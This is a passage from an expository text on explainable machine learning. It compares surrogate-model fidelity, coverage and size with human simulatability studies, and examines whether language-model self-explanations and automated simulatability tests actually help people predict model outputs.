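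On the income data, the pruned rule list from NN2Rules had a fidelity of 99.2%, against 94.9% for a decision tree from a simplified version of TREPAN. But the list has 553 rules, and Lal and Mithal's comparison of sizes leaves out the tree, so the two scores don't show which method gives the better explanation at a readable length.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) adds coverage to the trade-off. Coverage is how large a region of inputs the explanation model describes. In one toy example, a tree with seven leaves matches a black box on 92% of all inputs. If the tree only had to cover part of the input space, it could have higher fidelity with seven leaves, or the same fidelity with fewer. An analyst can fix any two of size, fidelity and coverage, and see how good the third can be. High fidelity is worthless when coverage is very low, because a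 constant model matches the black box perfectly wherever the black box gives only one answer.

Changing the coverage can also change the explanation itself, as changing how neighbours were generated did in Burger's experiments. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network on half-moon data and fitted logistic models within circles of different sizes around one case. Smaller circles mostly gave higher fidelity, but the weight of one feature was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. The researchers recommend showing users a range of radii instead of choosing one for them.

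### From size to understanding

Counting rules is only a rough measure of how hard an explanation is to follow. A more direct measure is simulatability, a person's ability to predict what the black box will output. The person takes the place of the explanation model, and her score is how often her predictions match the black box's outputs.

A simple calculation shows how fidelity and size both affect this score. Suppose a tree has fidelity *F*, and a reader works out the tree's answer correctly in a share *r* of cases. With yes-or-no answers, she predicts the black box correctly if both she and the tree are right, or if her slip happens to cancel the tree's error. If her slips are independent of the tree's errors, her score is

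$$p=Fr+(1-F)(1-r)$$

Larger trees have a higher *F* but usually a lower *r*. These figures are invented:

| Questions in tree | Fidelity | Reader follows the tree correctly | Reader predicts the black box correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99% | 79% |
| 4 | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 200 | 99% | 70% | 70% |

The reader predicts best with a tree of four questions, although the longer trees have higher fidelity. Real readers also bring their own knowledge and may ignore the explanation, so only experiments with people can show how well they predict.

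### How to test simulatability

Hase and Bansal (2020) used two kinds of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In a forward simulation test, people study examples with explanations and then predict the black box's outputs for new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see one input, the black box's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a related design in which people receive the model itself and calculate its output by hand before and after the input changes.

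Such tests are easy to get wrong, so Hase and Bansal built in four safeguards:

- They did not show explanations of the test inputs themselves. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability, which would give the answer away.
- They measured how well people predicted without explanations, so that they could subtract this baseline.
- They chose inputs so that the black box was right on half of them. Otherwise a person could score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the black box.
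- They required an answer for every input, so that an explanation covering only a few cases gained no advantage.

The study tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them. One black box classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person had a high income. Besides LIME, the explanations included Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output, and prototypes, which show a similar known case. A "decision boundary" explanation lists small changes that would reverse the output. A fifth explanation combined these four.

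Without explanations, people correctly predicted 62.7% of the system's outputs for film reviews and 70.7% for income. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy after they saw explanations, and their ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the income explanations showed the system's reasons.

| Explanation | Change, film reviews | Change, income | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
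| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about nine points. Even that result needs replication, because ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes also improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points.

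One of their examples suggests why so many explanations failed. The black box rated a sentence as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for that rating. The altered sentence had "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and didn't help people predict the new output, which was negative.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people in such studies see the same inputs twice, always without explanations first, so they may improve through practice. They instead assigned each person to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with an image classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Most also saw heatmaps on the first five images,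 marking the pixels that influenced the classifier. Six methods produced these heatmaps.

The results depended heavily on the task:

- One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds, people without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs, and people with heatmaps from the best method, Grad-CAM, predicted 84%.
- Another sorted leaves into two plant families. The best methods raised accuracy by about 13% relative to the baseline.
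- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method helped.

The researchers then compared usefulness with a common automatic score for faithfulness, which measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important are deleted. Across methods and tasks, the relationship between this score and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Some methods with top faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people.

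This comparison covers only 18 combinations of method and task, too few to establish that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. Heatmaps are also not models, so the finding does not apply directly to an explanation model's agreement rate. The comparison does show that an automatic score can rank explanations differently from the people who use them.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not what information it uses from those parts. A heatmap may highlight the ears without showing whether their shape or their colour matters. If both kinds of fox have similar-looking ears, a more accurate heatmap would not solve the problem.

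A bad explanation may be worse than none. In two of the study's three tasks, people who saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier did slightly worse than people who saw no heatmap. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) tested their explanations for both fidelity and usefulness, and also found that giving no explanation was sometimes better than giving certain kinds.

### Perfect fidelity and missed errors

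A black box's own formula is an explanation with perfect fidelity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how much seeing the formula helps people, using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two or eight features, and saw either the model's formula or only its predictions. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

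In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, behind even those who saw no formula. Both formulas had perfect fidelity, so the difference must come from how people used them. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same results.

Being able to predict the model's output did not help people notice its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In both experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected this error less than people who did not. The researchers suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the odd layout.

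The two later experiments qualify this finding. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing them the formula made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model. In the fourth, showing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but the effect almost disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. An explanation can therefore make it harder for people to notice a model's errors, but changing how they use the explanation may prevent that.

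These studies show that fidelity is not enough for understanding. But none of them varied an explanation model's fidelity while keeping its size and form the same, so they don't measure how much better a reader understands the black box when fidelity rises from, say, 85% to 95%.

### When the black box is a language model

A language model can generate an explanation of its own answer. This explanation has no agreement rate, but researchers can test whether it helps people predict the model's next answer.

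In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 volunteers and the language model GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become a question about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

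Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 700 predictions in each phase, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Participants clearly became much more confident without becoming much more accurate, though some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the questions a second time. A plausible detail in the explanation sometimes led a participant to abandon a correct prediction.

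Hong and Roth also gave the task to other language models, as a cheap substitute for human readers. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 points and a stronger one's by about 15, far more than the two points for people. The models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from declining less often. On the questions that people answered, the substitute made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

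Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a reason to distrust such substitutes. They asked four language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, models that saw only the task description and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it. Adding explanations gave only small gains for three of the four models.

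One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language model has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They wrote explanations that only matched labels to names, for example that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", and these scored higher than every real explanation method despite containing nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such a baseline in every test of this kind, and using harder tasks with more of the classifier's errors. They tested only models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

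### Can usefulness replace fidelity?

Even if fidelity does not guarantee understanding, asking people which explanations they find useful is no substitute for measuring it, because a false explanation can be clear and convincing. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant that her debts were too high. Applicants may find this easy to understand and rate it highly, even if the model refused many of them for missed payments. Some would then pay off debts and be refused again.

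*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) argues that readable explanations of a language model can give people unjustified confidence and hide how the model fails if they do not reflect its decision process. Sun therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility to readers and usefulness as separate qualities, each needing its own test.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. On the income data, people gave the combined explanation the second-highest rating, but it improved their predictions least.

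Simulatability is a better test than ratings because it checks people's predictions against the black box's actual outputs. A reader who believes the lender's story about debts will mispredict the applicants with missed payments. But a forward test still measures only agreement on outputs, so someone who mistook the late-fee tree for the lender's real rule would score well. A counterfactual test that changed only the fee would reveal the mistake.
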